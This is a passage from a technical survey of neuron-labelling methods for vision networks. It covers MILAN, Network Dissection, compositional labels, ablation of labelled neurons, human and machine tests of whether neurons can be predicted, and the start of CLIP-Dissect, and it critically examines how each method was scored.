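MILAN did best on all four, though the second term added only 0.01 on the last one. Part of its lead over Network Dissection is probably due to style, because BERTScore rewards text that reads like the crowd workers' sentences. MILAN learned to write from those sentences, while Network Dissection can produce only one label from its list, such as "crosswalk". A method that labels neurons with logical formulas, such as "animal and not dog", scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on the same test, but those scores are weak evidence of whether its formulas were correct.

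The last two columns may not be comparable, so MILAN's higher score may not mean that it agrees with people better than people agree with each other. The ExplainableML code, written for a later comparison on the same dataset, scores each machine description against all the human descriptions of the neuron, and the standard BERTScore software keeps the best match. If a description scores 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 against three people's descriptions, the best match is 0.45 but the average is 0.25. Hernandez and colleagues do not say whether they scored MILAN this way, or how they combined the three workers' descriptions to measure agreement. If MILAN's score is a best match and the human score is an average, that difference could account for the whole gap.

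Vague descriptions also have an advantage. If three descriptions are the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1, each is 1 away from the other two, but the centre is only 0.58 away from all three. A phrase near the middle of people's descriptions can therefore be closer to each description than the descriptions are to one another, even if one of them is exactly right. MILAN's phrases tend towards the middle. They average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's, and use about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600.

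*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* took this to its extreme by giving every neuron the same label, "depictions". The test used 103 neurons from the ResNet trained on ImageNet, chosen because at least two of their three human descriptions were similar. It measured similarity with CLIP, with a language model called MPNet, and with BERTScore before rescaling.

| Compared with the human descriptions | CLIP | MPNet | BERTScore |
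|---|---|---|---|
| "Depictions" for every neuron | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| The paper's own method | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| The human descriptions with each other | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

The label "depictions", which gives no information about any neuron, scored higher than both methods on all three measures. On two of them, it was also closer to the human descriptions than those descriptions were to each other. The paper attributes this to noise and disagreement among the workers, and concludes that MILANNOTATIONS is unreliable as a standard for comparing methods. Its results support that conclusion and are hardly self-serving, since its own method also lost to "depictions". But the scoring method is at least as responsible as the workers. "Long, thin objects" may be an excellent description of its neuron, but it would still score below "depictions"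 on this test if the other two workers had written something else.

The same problem limits what better captioning models can achieve on this dataset. Dani and colleagues trained two newer models on the descriptions and tested them on new neurons. Averaged over 13 tests, the newer models scored 0.381 and 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. If people's disagreement limits the scores, all three models could be close to the highest achievable score and still describe many neurons incorrectly.

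A fairer comparison between MILAN and people would set aside one worker's description of each neuron, then score that description and MILAN's phrase against the other two workers' descriptions. Neither would then have more texts to match, though vague phrases would still have an advantage.

### Noodle dishes and athletes

MILAN's mistakes are easier to interpret than its scores. It labelled one AlexNet neuron "noodle dishes" because it mistook brass instruments for noodles, while a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". For a BigGAN neuron that a person called "sea life", MILAN produced only "similar color patterns". It labelled a DINO neuron "athletes", although the highlighted regions showed the crowd behind them. For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes.

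MILAN can misidentify what the images show, which a person would seldom do. It processes them with a network trained on ImageNet's categories and takes its vocabulary from the workers' descriptions, so it does worst on things that are rare in both. However, some of its errors resemble those of hurried people, such as describing the most obvious part of a picture instead of the highlighted one.

Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison with human text mainly as a sanity check. They argue that the real test is whether the labels are useful, and they use them to choose which neurons to remove. They also describe the labels as partial and possibly noisy, and say that MILAN should complement careful expert review, not replace it.

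### What the 15 images leave out

People and MILAN are both limited to the images that activate a neuron most strongly. Hernandez and colleagues define a neuron's exemplars as all inputs to which it responds above a threshold, but keep only 15 images because the full set would be far too large. Suppose a neuron in a late layer produces a 7 × 7 map for each of 50,000 photographs. That gives 2.45 million values, and the top 1% contains 24,500 of them. Fifteen images can show at most 15 × 49 = 735 of these, so workers would see no more than 3% of the neuron's strong responses.

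The other 97% often seems to differ from the first 3% enough to matter, judging by the neurons that researchers have examined at every level of response. Three workers could agree on "flags" for CLIP's East Africa neuron and miss its more frequent responses to people's ethnicity, or agree on "curves" for InceptionV1's best-studied curve detector and miss nearly half of its output.

The choice of 15 images also depends on how researchers rank them. For MILANNOTATIONS, they ranked images by the single highest value in the activation map. If one photograph produces a response of 20 at one position and 0 at the other 48, and another produces 5 everywhere, the first ranks higher by its maximum (20 against 5) and the second by its average (5 against 0.4). Ranking by the maximum favours small, striking details, while the average favours textures and backgrounds, so the same neuron could get two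 different labels, each correct for the images shown. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* ranked images by the average for its human ratings of labels, and acknowledges that the maximum would probably have suited MILAN better.

That paper also tested whether labels could be used to find neurons that detect categories from other datasets, such as CIFAR-10. It labelled the neurons in the last group of layers of a 50-layer ResNet and, for each category, chose the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the category's name. It then measured how often a photograph from that category activated the neuron more than a photograph from outside it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Neurons chosen using MILAN's labels scored 59% for CIFAR-10 and 65% for both CIFAR-100 and Places365. Neurons chosen using the rival method's labels scored 70%, 74% and 71%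 respectively, so these layers contained better detectors than the ones chosen using MILAN's labels.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* attributes MILAN's low figures to vague labels. Labels that are right for a neuron's 15 strongest images but wrong for the rest would also produce low figures, and this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The rival labels were also based on strongly activating images, and even the neurons selected using those labels ranked photographs in the wrong order more than a quarter of the time.

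## Removing neurons according to what their descriptions say

Most of the ablation experiments so far chose neurons by the damage their removal did and afterwards looked at what those neurons respond to. Once every neuron has a description, researchers can instead choose neurons by what the descriptions say, remove them and measure the effect. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* did this twice with the phrases that MILAN writes from a neuron's exemplar images. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, neurons described with many adjectives mattered more than neurons described with many nouns. Removing a few of the neurons that respond to text improved the accuracy of another classifier, which had learned to read category names printed on its photographs.

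### Adjectives, nouns and prepositions

Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe 1,024 neurons in an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet: 64 in the first layer, and 64, 128, 256 and 512 at the ends of the four groups of blocks. They scored each description in seven ways. Four scores count its nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions. The other three measure its length, how deeply its grammar is nested, and how far apart in meaning its two least similar words are. For each score, they removed the highest-scoring neurons first, 2% at a time (about 20 neurons), and tested the network on ImageNet's validation photographs after every step. They also removed neurons in random order five times.

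Accuracy fell faster when removal started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when it started with neurons whose descriptions had many nouns, or when neurons were removed at random. Adjectives mostly describe attributes such as colour, and prepositions describe relations, as in "the area on top of the line". Removing neurons whose descriptions joined very different words, such as the one for dog faces and cupcakes, reduced accuracy less than removing neurons at random.

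This result would be surprising if a classifier depended mainly on its detectors for objects such as beds and aeroplanes, because object detectors are described with nouns. But MILAN writes a phrase for every neuron, including those that nobody could describe, so the experiment does not compare nameable neurons with unnameable ones. The scores also depend on wording, since the same neuron could be described as "striped surfaces", which contains an adjective, or "stripes", which does not. MILAN uses adjectives about twice as often as the crowd workers did.

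A more serious problem is that adjective neurons are most common in early layers, while neurons described with very different words are most common in late ones. Later layers depend on the output of early ones, and Ghorbani and Zou found most of Inception-v3's most valuable neurons in its early layers. Early layers are also small, so if the first 20 neurons removed all came from the first layer, the network would lose almost a third of that layer. Twenty neurons drawn at random would include only one or two from it, and about ten of the 512 in the last group. Removing neurons by their adjectives could therefore do more damage than removing them at random, even if adjectives were unrelated to a neuron's importance within its layer.

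The size of this effect depends on how unevenly adjectives are spread across the layers. In the crowd workers' descriptions of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24% of the words for the first layer to 10% for the last. In the 152-layer ResNet, they fall only from 12% to 9%. Neurons described with prepositions are most common in the middle layers, so the problem is probably smaller for them. It remains because half of the 1,024 neurons are in the last group, so selecting neurons by any property that is rare there means a larger share of the removals come from earlier layers. A fairer comparison would draw the random neurons from the same layers in the same proportions, but Hernandez and colleagues do not report one.

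They also suggest that neurons responding to unrelated things make a network easier to fool. MILAN described one such neuron as responding to animals and vehicles. When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network labelled the image "amphibian". ImageNet's "amphibian" category contains amphibious vehicles, so the label was nearly right, but the researchers took it to mean an animal.

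### Neurons that read the category name

For the second experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a new 18-layer ResNet on ten ImageNet categories, with 1,000 photographs each. They printed the correct category name in the top-left corner of half of these training photographs, so the network could learn to read the answer instead of recognising the object. They then tested it on 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen names, most of them wrong. The network classified 58.8% correctly, compared with 69.9% when the test photographs had no misleading names.

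The descriptions of 300 of the 1,024 neurons contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers removed each of these neurons on its own and measured the effect on held-out photographs of the same kind as the training ones. They then removed the neurons one after another, starting with those whose removal had the least effect. After 13 removals, accuracy on the misleading photographs had risen by 4.9 percentage points, or 49 photographs. When they ranked and removed neurons the same way but ignored the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point, so the descriptions supplied information that the ranking did not.

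The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the number of neurons to remove by checking accuracy on the misleading photographs, which someone repairing a real classifier might not have. If the researchers had instead stopped just before accuracy on the held-out photographs began to fall permanently, they would have removed eight neurons and gained 3.1 points. The misleading names had lowered accuracy by 11.1 points, so the first method recovered 44% of the loss and the second would have recovered 28%.

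The ranking may explain why removing the neurons did not recover more accuracy. Half of the held-out photographs showed the correct name, so a neuron that read names well raised accuracy on those photographs and was ranked as important. The first 13 neurons removed were the ones that mattered least to accuracy when the text was correct, and they were probably not the neurons most responsible for reading text. Ranking the neurons on photographs without any text might have led to a larger gain.

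A semantic neuron can thus improve accuracy on one set of photographs and reduce it on another. Ablation on ordinary test photographs would miss the harm. In the biased classifier, it would show that the best text-reading neurons were useful, but they helped only when the printed names were correct.

### Labels built with AND, OR and NOT

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) looked for a link between neurons' labels and accuracy without removing any neurons. They first extended Network Dissection with labels that can combine up to ten concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

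Combining concepts can raise the IoU in two ways. OR adds regions that a single concept leaves out, and AND NOT takes away regions where the neuron is inactive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron marks 1,000 pixels:

| Label | Pixels the label covers | Of these, marked by the neuron | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 3,000 | 500 | 500/3,500 = 0.14 |
| water OR river | 4,500 | 800 | 800/4,700 = 0.17 |
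| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 2,500 | 750 | 750/2,750 = 0.27 |

There are too many combinations of concepts to try them all. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which keeps the ten labels with the highest IoU, extends each with every available concept, and again keeps the top ten. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach them (AND, OR and AND NOT), each step tests about 33,000 labels. Beam search can miss the best label because it drops any combination whose first few concepts score poorly on their own.

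Mu and Andreas applied this to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of that rise was inevitable, since allowing longer labels cannot lower the best score. But the longer labels also corrected some misleading ones. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept label had an IoU of 0.17 and listed volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

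When each label was a single concept, many neurons shared one, including 15 labelled "pool table" and 12 labelled "house". When labels could combine up to three concepts, 97% of them were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the neurons are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. They may be right, but there are billions of possible three-concept labels, so even neurons with almost the same function would seldom get identical ones.

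Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons and their ten-concept labels by hand. They judged that 88 (69%) detected a meaningful combination of concepts and 40 (31%) were polysemantic. For 28 of the 88, the words in the label had no obvious connection, although the images did. One of these labels was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for a neuron that responds to vertical rails, which are not in the list of concepts. A person still had to look at the images to see what the computer-generated label meant. The example also shows that a neuron can respond to related things even when the words in its label are very different.

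### Accuracy while a neuron is active

Mu and Andreas measured how accurate the network was on the inputs that activated each neuron. In the scene classifier, accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU. The correlation was 0.31, so differences in IoU account for about 10% of the variation in accuracy.

The researchers repeated the test on a network for natural language inference, which decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Here the labels combined individual words, parts of speech and the amount of overlap between the sentences. The correlation was −0.60, so the network tended to do worse when its easily explained neurons were active. One of them responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushes the network towards answering "contradiction", a rule that is easy to describe but doesn't require understanding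 the sentences.

Mu and Andreas conclude that the link between interpretability and accuracy depends on which concepts the labels can contain. The objects in the scene classifier's list help identify a scene, but single words are mostly unreliable clues to whether one sentence follows from another. This is a good reason not to expect nameable neurons to be useful in general.

Neither correlation shows that the neurons caused the right or wrong answers. Suppose billiard rooms are easy to recognise and pool tables are easy to outline. A pool-table neuron would then have a high IoU and be active mostly when the network was right, even if the later layers did not use its output. Only removing the neuron would show whether it contributed to the answers.

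### An igloo in a corridor

Mu and Andreas came closer to testing causes when they used the labels to make the networks misclassify images. The neurons they studied feed directly into the output layer, so a single weight shows how strongly each one supports a given class. They looked for neurons whose labels were a questionable basis for the class they supported, and edited a photograph to match the label.

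One neuron that supports "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room". Another neuron, which supports "swimming hole", responds to water that is not blue. Colouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto", and did so in several other networks trained on the same photographs. Adding the igloo changed the answer only in the network that Mu and Andreas had studied. This suggests that networks learn to associate blue water with grottoes from the training photographs, while the association between igloos and clean rooms arose by chance in training one network.

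Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the language network output "contradiction", even though the first sentence of the pair described three women preparing a meal.

Mu and Andreas predicted the mistakes from the labels, as in the case of the written words that fool CLIP. This is better evidence than finding a plausible label after the mistake, but they show selected examples and give no overall success rate. Adding an igloo caused the predicted mistake fairly reliably if the igloo was large enough, while a similar edit that changed the prediction from street to fire escape was less reliable. An igloo also activates many neurons besides the one they had in mind. They warn against treating the labels as proof of cause, or a missing label as proof that a network has not learned a concept.

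### Repairing a melanoma classifier

Later researchers have tried to use labels to repair networks in more realistic settings. Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They labelled each neuron automatically, using a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin to compare the neuron's exemplar images with a list of phrases. Some neurons responded to real signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil. Others responded to plasters, rulers or reddened skin, which should not affect the diagnosis. Plasters and red skin made the network less likely to predict melanoma.

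The researchers used such labels to choose 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, and removed them. For comparison, they retrained the network after discarding photographs with these features and adding artificial plasters, rulers and red tints to others at random. Both methods improved accuracy on clean photographs, most clearly for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

Dreyer and colleagues then added the misleading features to clean test photographs. These features affected the network with 40 neurons removed almost as much as the original, and a red tint still lowered the edited network's accuracy on conditions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the added features. The test somewhat favours retraining, because the retraining used similarly altered images. The tint also covers the whole picture, including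 the mole, rather than only the surrounding skin. Still, removing every neuron labelled as responding to red skin did not remove the network's sensitivity to red. The remaining neurons may carry the same information in combinations that no single label describes, as they did when researchers rotated AlexNet's neurons.

### Removing graffiti and written words from transformers

If the information is in combinations of neurons, removing labelled combinations should work better than removing single neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested this with features from sparse autoencoders, which Gorton had used on InceptionV1. The researchers labelled about 6,600 features by hand. In a separate blind comparison, they and 16 people from outside the field rated such features easier to interpret than single neurons, and this held in every layer.

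Photographs of freight cars in ImageNet often show graffiti, and the vision transformer had learned to treat graffiti as evidence of a freight car. The researchers examined one photograph, traced the problem to a single graffiti feature, and removed that feature. They did the same for six other categories with similar problems. They then compared photographs of the real object with photographs that showed only the misleading clue. The probability that the real object received the higher score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, averaged over the categories, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training photographs in each category reached 0.917. Removing one feature per category therefore achieved most of that method's improvement, though people had to recognise the feature first.

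Other recent methods choose which parts of a network to remove by measuring their behaviour, without using descriptions. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removes features that are more active on average when a misleading clue is present than when it is absent. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues remove attention heads, the parallel units within each attention layer that pass information between image patches. They print text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and rank CLIP's heads by how much of their attention falls on it. They then remove heads in that order, skipping any whose removal does not help against misleading text, and stop before accuracy on ordinary photographs drops by a full percentage point.

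The method removed at most about 10% of the heads in the five versions of CLIP that Hufe and colleagues tested. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs with misleading text rose by 17 to 22 points, and accuracy on the same categories without added text fell by less than one point. These gains are much larger than the 4.9 points from removing MILAN's text neurons, but the comparison isn't fair because Hufe and colleagues used photographs with misleading text to choose the heads, and CLIP reads far better than a small ResNet trained on ten printed words. A model edited to ignore text is also no use for reading signs. The edit protects only the image summary that CLIP uses for classification, so text can still affect other models that use CLIP's values for individual patches.

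Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identified the text-reading heads without category labels. They split each head's output into sparse features and gave each feature two scores. The first measures how similar the feature's exemplar images look. Exemplars for an object feature look alike (all Siamese cats, for example), while those for a text feature share only similar lettering. The second measures how strongly patches containing text support the feature when text is added to unlabelled photographs. Shifting the attention of heads with many text features away from the image patches improved accuracy on misleading photographs by up to 46.9% and lowered it on ordinary ones by at most about 1%. A second version, which suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong, almost eliminated that loss.

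Liu and colleagues took their similarity measure from Dreyer and colleagues, who designed it to estimate how easily people can tell what a neuron's images have in common. A feature that responds to one particular string of letters scores as hard to interpret on that measure, although anyone who noticed the letters could label it exactly.

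## Testing whether people can predict what a neuron responds to

Agreement between written labels is hard to measure because two people can understand a neuron equally well and still describe it in different words. Some researchers instead show people images that activate a neuron and ask them to predict how it will respond to new ones. They can then check the predictions against the neuron's actual responses, without comparing written descriptions.

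### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task for neurons inside a network. A person sees nine images that strongly activate one neuron and nine that activate it least. They also see two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's range, and pick the one they think activates the neuron more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

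The person does not need to name what the images share. Someone who has seen nine pictures of vertical rails can pick out a fence without having a word for the pattern. But they can also answer correctly without understanding exactly what the neuron responds to. For the neuron that responds to grass near animals, anyone thinking of "grass", "animals" or "countryside" would choose a sheep in a meadow over a kitchen.

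Borowski and colleagues tested InceptionV1 with ten people and then with another 23. They tried both photographs and computer-generated images as examples:

| Examples shown | Correct with photographs | Correct with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment, one strong | 73% | about 65% |

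Without any examples, people were right close to 50% of the time, so generated images helped. Ordinary photographs helped more, and people who saw them were also more confident and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. The new images were photographs too, which gives photographs an advantage as examples. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a neuron is to know how it behaves on natural images.

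People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who did not, although with 23 participants the study could have detected only a large difference. Neurons that other researchers had picked out as especially clear were not significantly easier than random ones. The scores are meant as an upper limit, because the two new images come from the extremes of the neuron's range of responses. Even so, Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when people chose correctly, and could not explain how those people had done it.

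### Nine networks, old and new

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to test whether better networks have neurons that are easier to understand. They chose nine networks, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Most had learned from ImageNet's million or so photographs, and two had first learned from 400 million captioned images. They drew 84 neurons at random from each network, and 30 workers on Mechanical Turk judged each neuron. Across all versions of the experiment, they collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 neurons, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks.

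With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers scored lower, but most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones. The study gives good evidence that size and extra training data don't make networks much easier to understand, but much weaker evidence that newer networks are harder to understand.

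The nine networks classify between about 60% and 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Zimmermann and colleagues found no relationship between this accuracy and people's scores with photographs, but scores with generated images fell as accuracy rose.

They then ran a harder version of the task with two networks, a ResNet-50 and CLIP's version of it. The examples stayed the same, but the new strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's responses instead of the very top, and the weakly activating one was similarly less extreme. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more than about 1.27 million of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set do. Yet people's scores dropped sharply with photographs as examples and almost to 50% with generated images. Scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

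As with the monarch butterfly and curve neurons, knowing what a neuron's most strongly activating images have in common is not enough to predict most of its behaviour.

### Right answers by elimination

If all nine weakly activating images show maize, and one of the two new photographs does too, people can tell that the other is the answer without knowing what the neuron detects. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what it detects. People should then have been guessing, with a 50% chance of being right. They were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32.

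In the 2023 study, the ResNet scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines, which leaves 23 points for the ResNet and about 26 for the transformer and reverses their order. But subtraction puts the ResNet at a disadvantage, because it could gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while the transformer could gain 46. Both gained about 57% of what was possible, so by that measure they are level. The control experiment is a good reason to distrust small differences between networks, including the transformer's lead after subtraction.

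### Replacing the judges with a similarity measure

GoogLeNet has about 7,000 neurons, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that judging all of them this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. That is about $3.60 per neuron, or 15 times what three written descriptions cost.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore had a computer do the task. They used DreamSim, a program trained to match people's judgements of how alike two images look. Let E⁺ be the nine strongly activating examples and E⁻ the nine weakly activating ones. Let q⁺ be the new image that activates the neuron and q⁻ the one that does not. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between an image q and the examples in E, the gap between the two new images is

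gap = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)].

A standard S-shaped function turns the gap into a probability of choosing correctly:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × gap)).

The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises with the gap. The neuron's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images. With invented similarities, one pair might look like this:

| New image | Similarity to strong examples | Similarity to weak examples | Difference |
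|---|---|---|---|
| Activates the neuron | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Does not activate it | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The gap is 0.35. The paper gives α as 0.16, but similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would limit scores to about 0.65. The easiest neurons score 0.99, so the calculation presumably divides by 0.16 instead, which gives a probability of 0.90 in the example.

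Elimination inflates this score as well. Suppose both new images have a similarity of 0.30 to the strong examples, but their similarities to the weak examples are 0.25 and 0.50. The gap is then 0.25 and the probability 0.83, entirely because of the weak examples. DreamSim also compares whole images, so a neuron that responds to a small detail in otherwise varied pictures might score low even if a person would spot the detail.

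### How well the score matches people

Zimmermann and colleagues set α using 5% of the neurons that people had judged in 2023. Across all the neurons people had judged, the correlation between the machine's scores and people's was 0.80. The researchers estimate that noise in the human scores limits this correlation to about 0.82. Each human score is based on about 30 answers, so if people are truly right about a neuron 80% of the time, their score can easily fall anywhere between 65% and 95%.

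Comparing averages for whole networks gave a correlation of 0.98, which is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers 14 experimental conditions, because the researchers tested two of the nine networks in several settings. The harder versions of the task seem to cause much of the spread in scores, since all nine networks scored close to 80% on the easy one. Two older similarity measures also reached about 0.98 for whole networks, but only about 0.5 and 0.7 for individual neurons.

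In a more demanding test, Zimmermann and colleagues used the machine to predict people's scores on neurons that nobody had yet tested. They picked the 42 neurons with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest from GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. The highest averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the lowest averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. The 236 people recruited to do the task did better on the high-scoring neurons than on random ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones. The correlation between their scores and the machine's was 0.85. The machine is therefore a good substitute for people on this task, though its scores have the same weaknesses as the task itself.

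### Seventy million neurons

| | People, 2023 | Machine, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9 | 835 |
| Neurons | 767 | over 70 million |
| Cost | at least $12,000 | about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor |

The machine scored more than 90,000 neurons for every one that people judged in 2023. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that having people do the same work would cost over a billion dollars. That works out to the average cost per neuron of the whole 2023 study, including generated images and harder tasks. At their earlier estimate of $3.60 per neuron, the total would be about $250 million, which is also unaffordable.

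The average scores of the 835 networks ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. GoogLeNet, on which the Circuits team had spent thousands of hours, scored highest and may be the easiest to label by hand, so other networks would probably be harder.

The best neurons scored about 0.95 in almost every network. Most of the difference between networks came from their worst neurons. In some networks, a separate group of neurons scored only slightly above 0.5, which suggests that nobody could make sense of them from their examples.

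### More accurate networks have less recognisable neurons

Across the 835 networks, those that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower average scores. The paper's text gives the correlation as −0.5, or −0.55 when calculated from rankings, while its graph shows −0.54 and −0.59. Either way, accuracy accounts for between a quarter and a third of the variation in average scores.

The correlation between higher accuracy and lower scores could also be partly due to differences in the networks' mix of layers, rather than to accuracy itself. Zimmermann and colleagues found lower scores in layers that only rescale values than in convolutional and fully connected layers. Layer normalisation, which ConvNeXt and other recent designs use, was among the lowest-scoring of the common types. Wider layers had higher scores.

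To hold the design constant, they trained one ResNet-50 for 100 epochs and scored it after each epoch. The average score rose to about 0.93 in the first epoch, when class selectivity also rises steeply, and then fell for the rest of training while accuracy went up. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which help because even a patch of blue makes a fish slightly more likely. It later replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder for people to recognise. This would explain the decline, but they present it as a hypothesis, and they followed only one network.

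These results count against the idea that a network becomes accurate by making its neurons more recognisable. If it did, the best classifiers should have the highest scores, and scores should rise with accuracy during training. The results agree with the selectivity experiments, in which some networks lost many of their class-selective neurons and remained accurate.

But an average is a poor guide to how many recognisable neurons a network has. The 835 networks have an average of about 84,000 neurons, compared with GoogLeNet's 7,000. If 90% of GoogLeNet's neurons were recognisable and only 70% of those in a network of average size, GoogLeNet would have 6,300 and the other network 58,800. The larger network could have many more detectors for beds and snow, as well as many neurons that nobody understands.

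A comparison of whole networks also does not show which neurons a network uses. An accurate network might depend heavily on a few recognisable neurons, while a less accurate one might have many and make little use of most of them. Only removing neurons (ablation) could settle this, and Zimmermann and colleagues removed none. Their score would be a good way to choose which neurons to remove, because it does not depend on a list of concepts, as Network Dissection does, or on the wording of a description.

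### Neurons or mixtures of neurons?

A low score for single neurons may also mean that a network stores recognisable features in mixtures of neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this with 481 people, who gave 16,835 responses about a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. They adapted the two-image task and tried to make the subject of the weakly activating images less of a clue.

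For each of 80 neurons per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and broke the whole layer's responses to those images down into ten mixtures of neurons. They kept the mixture that was most often the strongest. People recognised the pattern in these mixtures more reliably than in the single neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The ResNet-50 was easier to understand than the VGG-16 when people judged mixtures, but this difference did not show when they judged single neurons. Some of the negative correlation across the 835 networks could likewise come from the way accurate networks store their features rather than from which features they have.

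The machine score gives less support for mixtures. In a small exploratory test, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic difference in machine score between a layer's neurons and the features that two kinds of sparse autoencoder extracted from it. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because they come from different networks and different methods for finding mixtures.

### Asking where and what instead

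Another version of the task shows the same photograph twice, with a different part covered each time, so that people can't rule out an image by its subject. They judge which covered version the neuron would respond to more strongly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of this kind in which a vision transformer was significantly harder to understand than a ResNet-50 or a VGG-16. However, the neurons tested came from the output layer, where each one stands for a category.

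In their main 2026 experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a feature, maps of where the feature was active, and a generated image. Some people then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph, and others described the feature in a sentence. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people about six vision transformers. The features came from sparse autoencoders, so the results are not directly about neurons.

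A score of 50 means that people's clicks did no better than the feature's average response across the image, and 100 is a perfect hit. Clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled categories, and between 71 and 80 for four newer models of similar size, including CLIP and two versions of DINO. People's descriptions of the newer models' features also agreed less with one another. When the researchers compared averages for the six models, features that were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to understand. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among individual neurons and found no reliable one.

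Six models are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to accuracy. They found correlations between −0.48 and −0.60 between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy, about the same as across the 835 networks, but with six models a rank correlation has to reach almost −0.9 to be statistically significant.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. They felt most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which came last of the six models both for clicks and for agreement between descriptions.

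## Automatic labels and the human judgements they still need

A program can now label nearly 4,000 neurons in under four minutes, but paying people to check those labels thoroughly would cost about $8,400. That is nine times as much as paying crowd workers to write three descriptions of every neuron. It is still hard to tell which labels are right, and many neurons have no label that fits.

### Matching neurons with words

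MILAN learned to write labels from human descriptions of neurons, and Network Dissection needed photographs with outlined objects. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs only a list of possible words and unlabelled photographs, called probing images. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words and ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. CLIP, the model that learned to match pictures with text, links the words to the photographs.

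First, CLIP converts each photograph i into a list of numbers Iᵢ and each word j into a list Tⱼ. Their product,

Pᵢⱼ = Iᵢ · Tⱼ,

is high if the word suits the photograph. This gives a matrix with one row per photograph and one column per word. It has a billion values, but the program calculates them once and uses them for every neuron.
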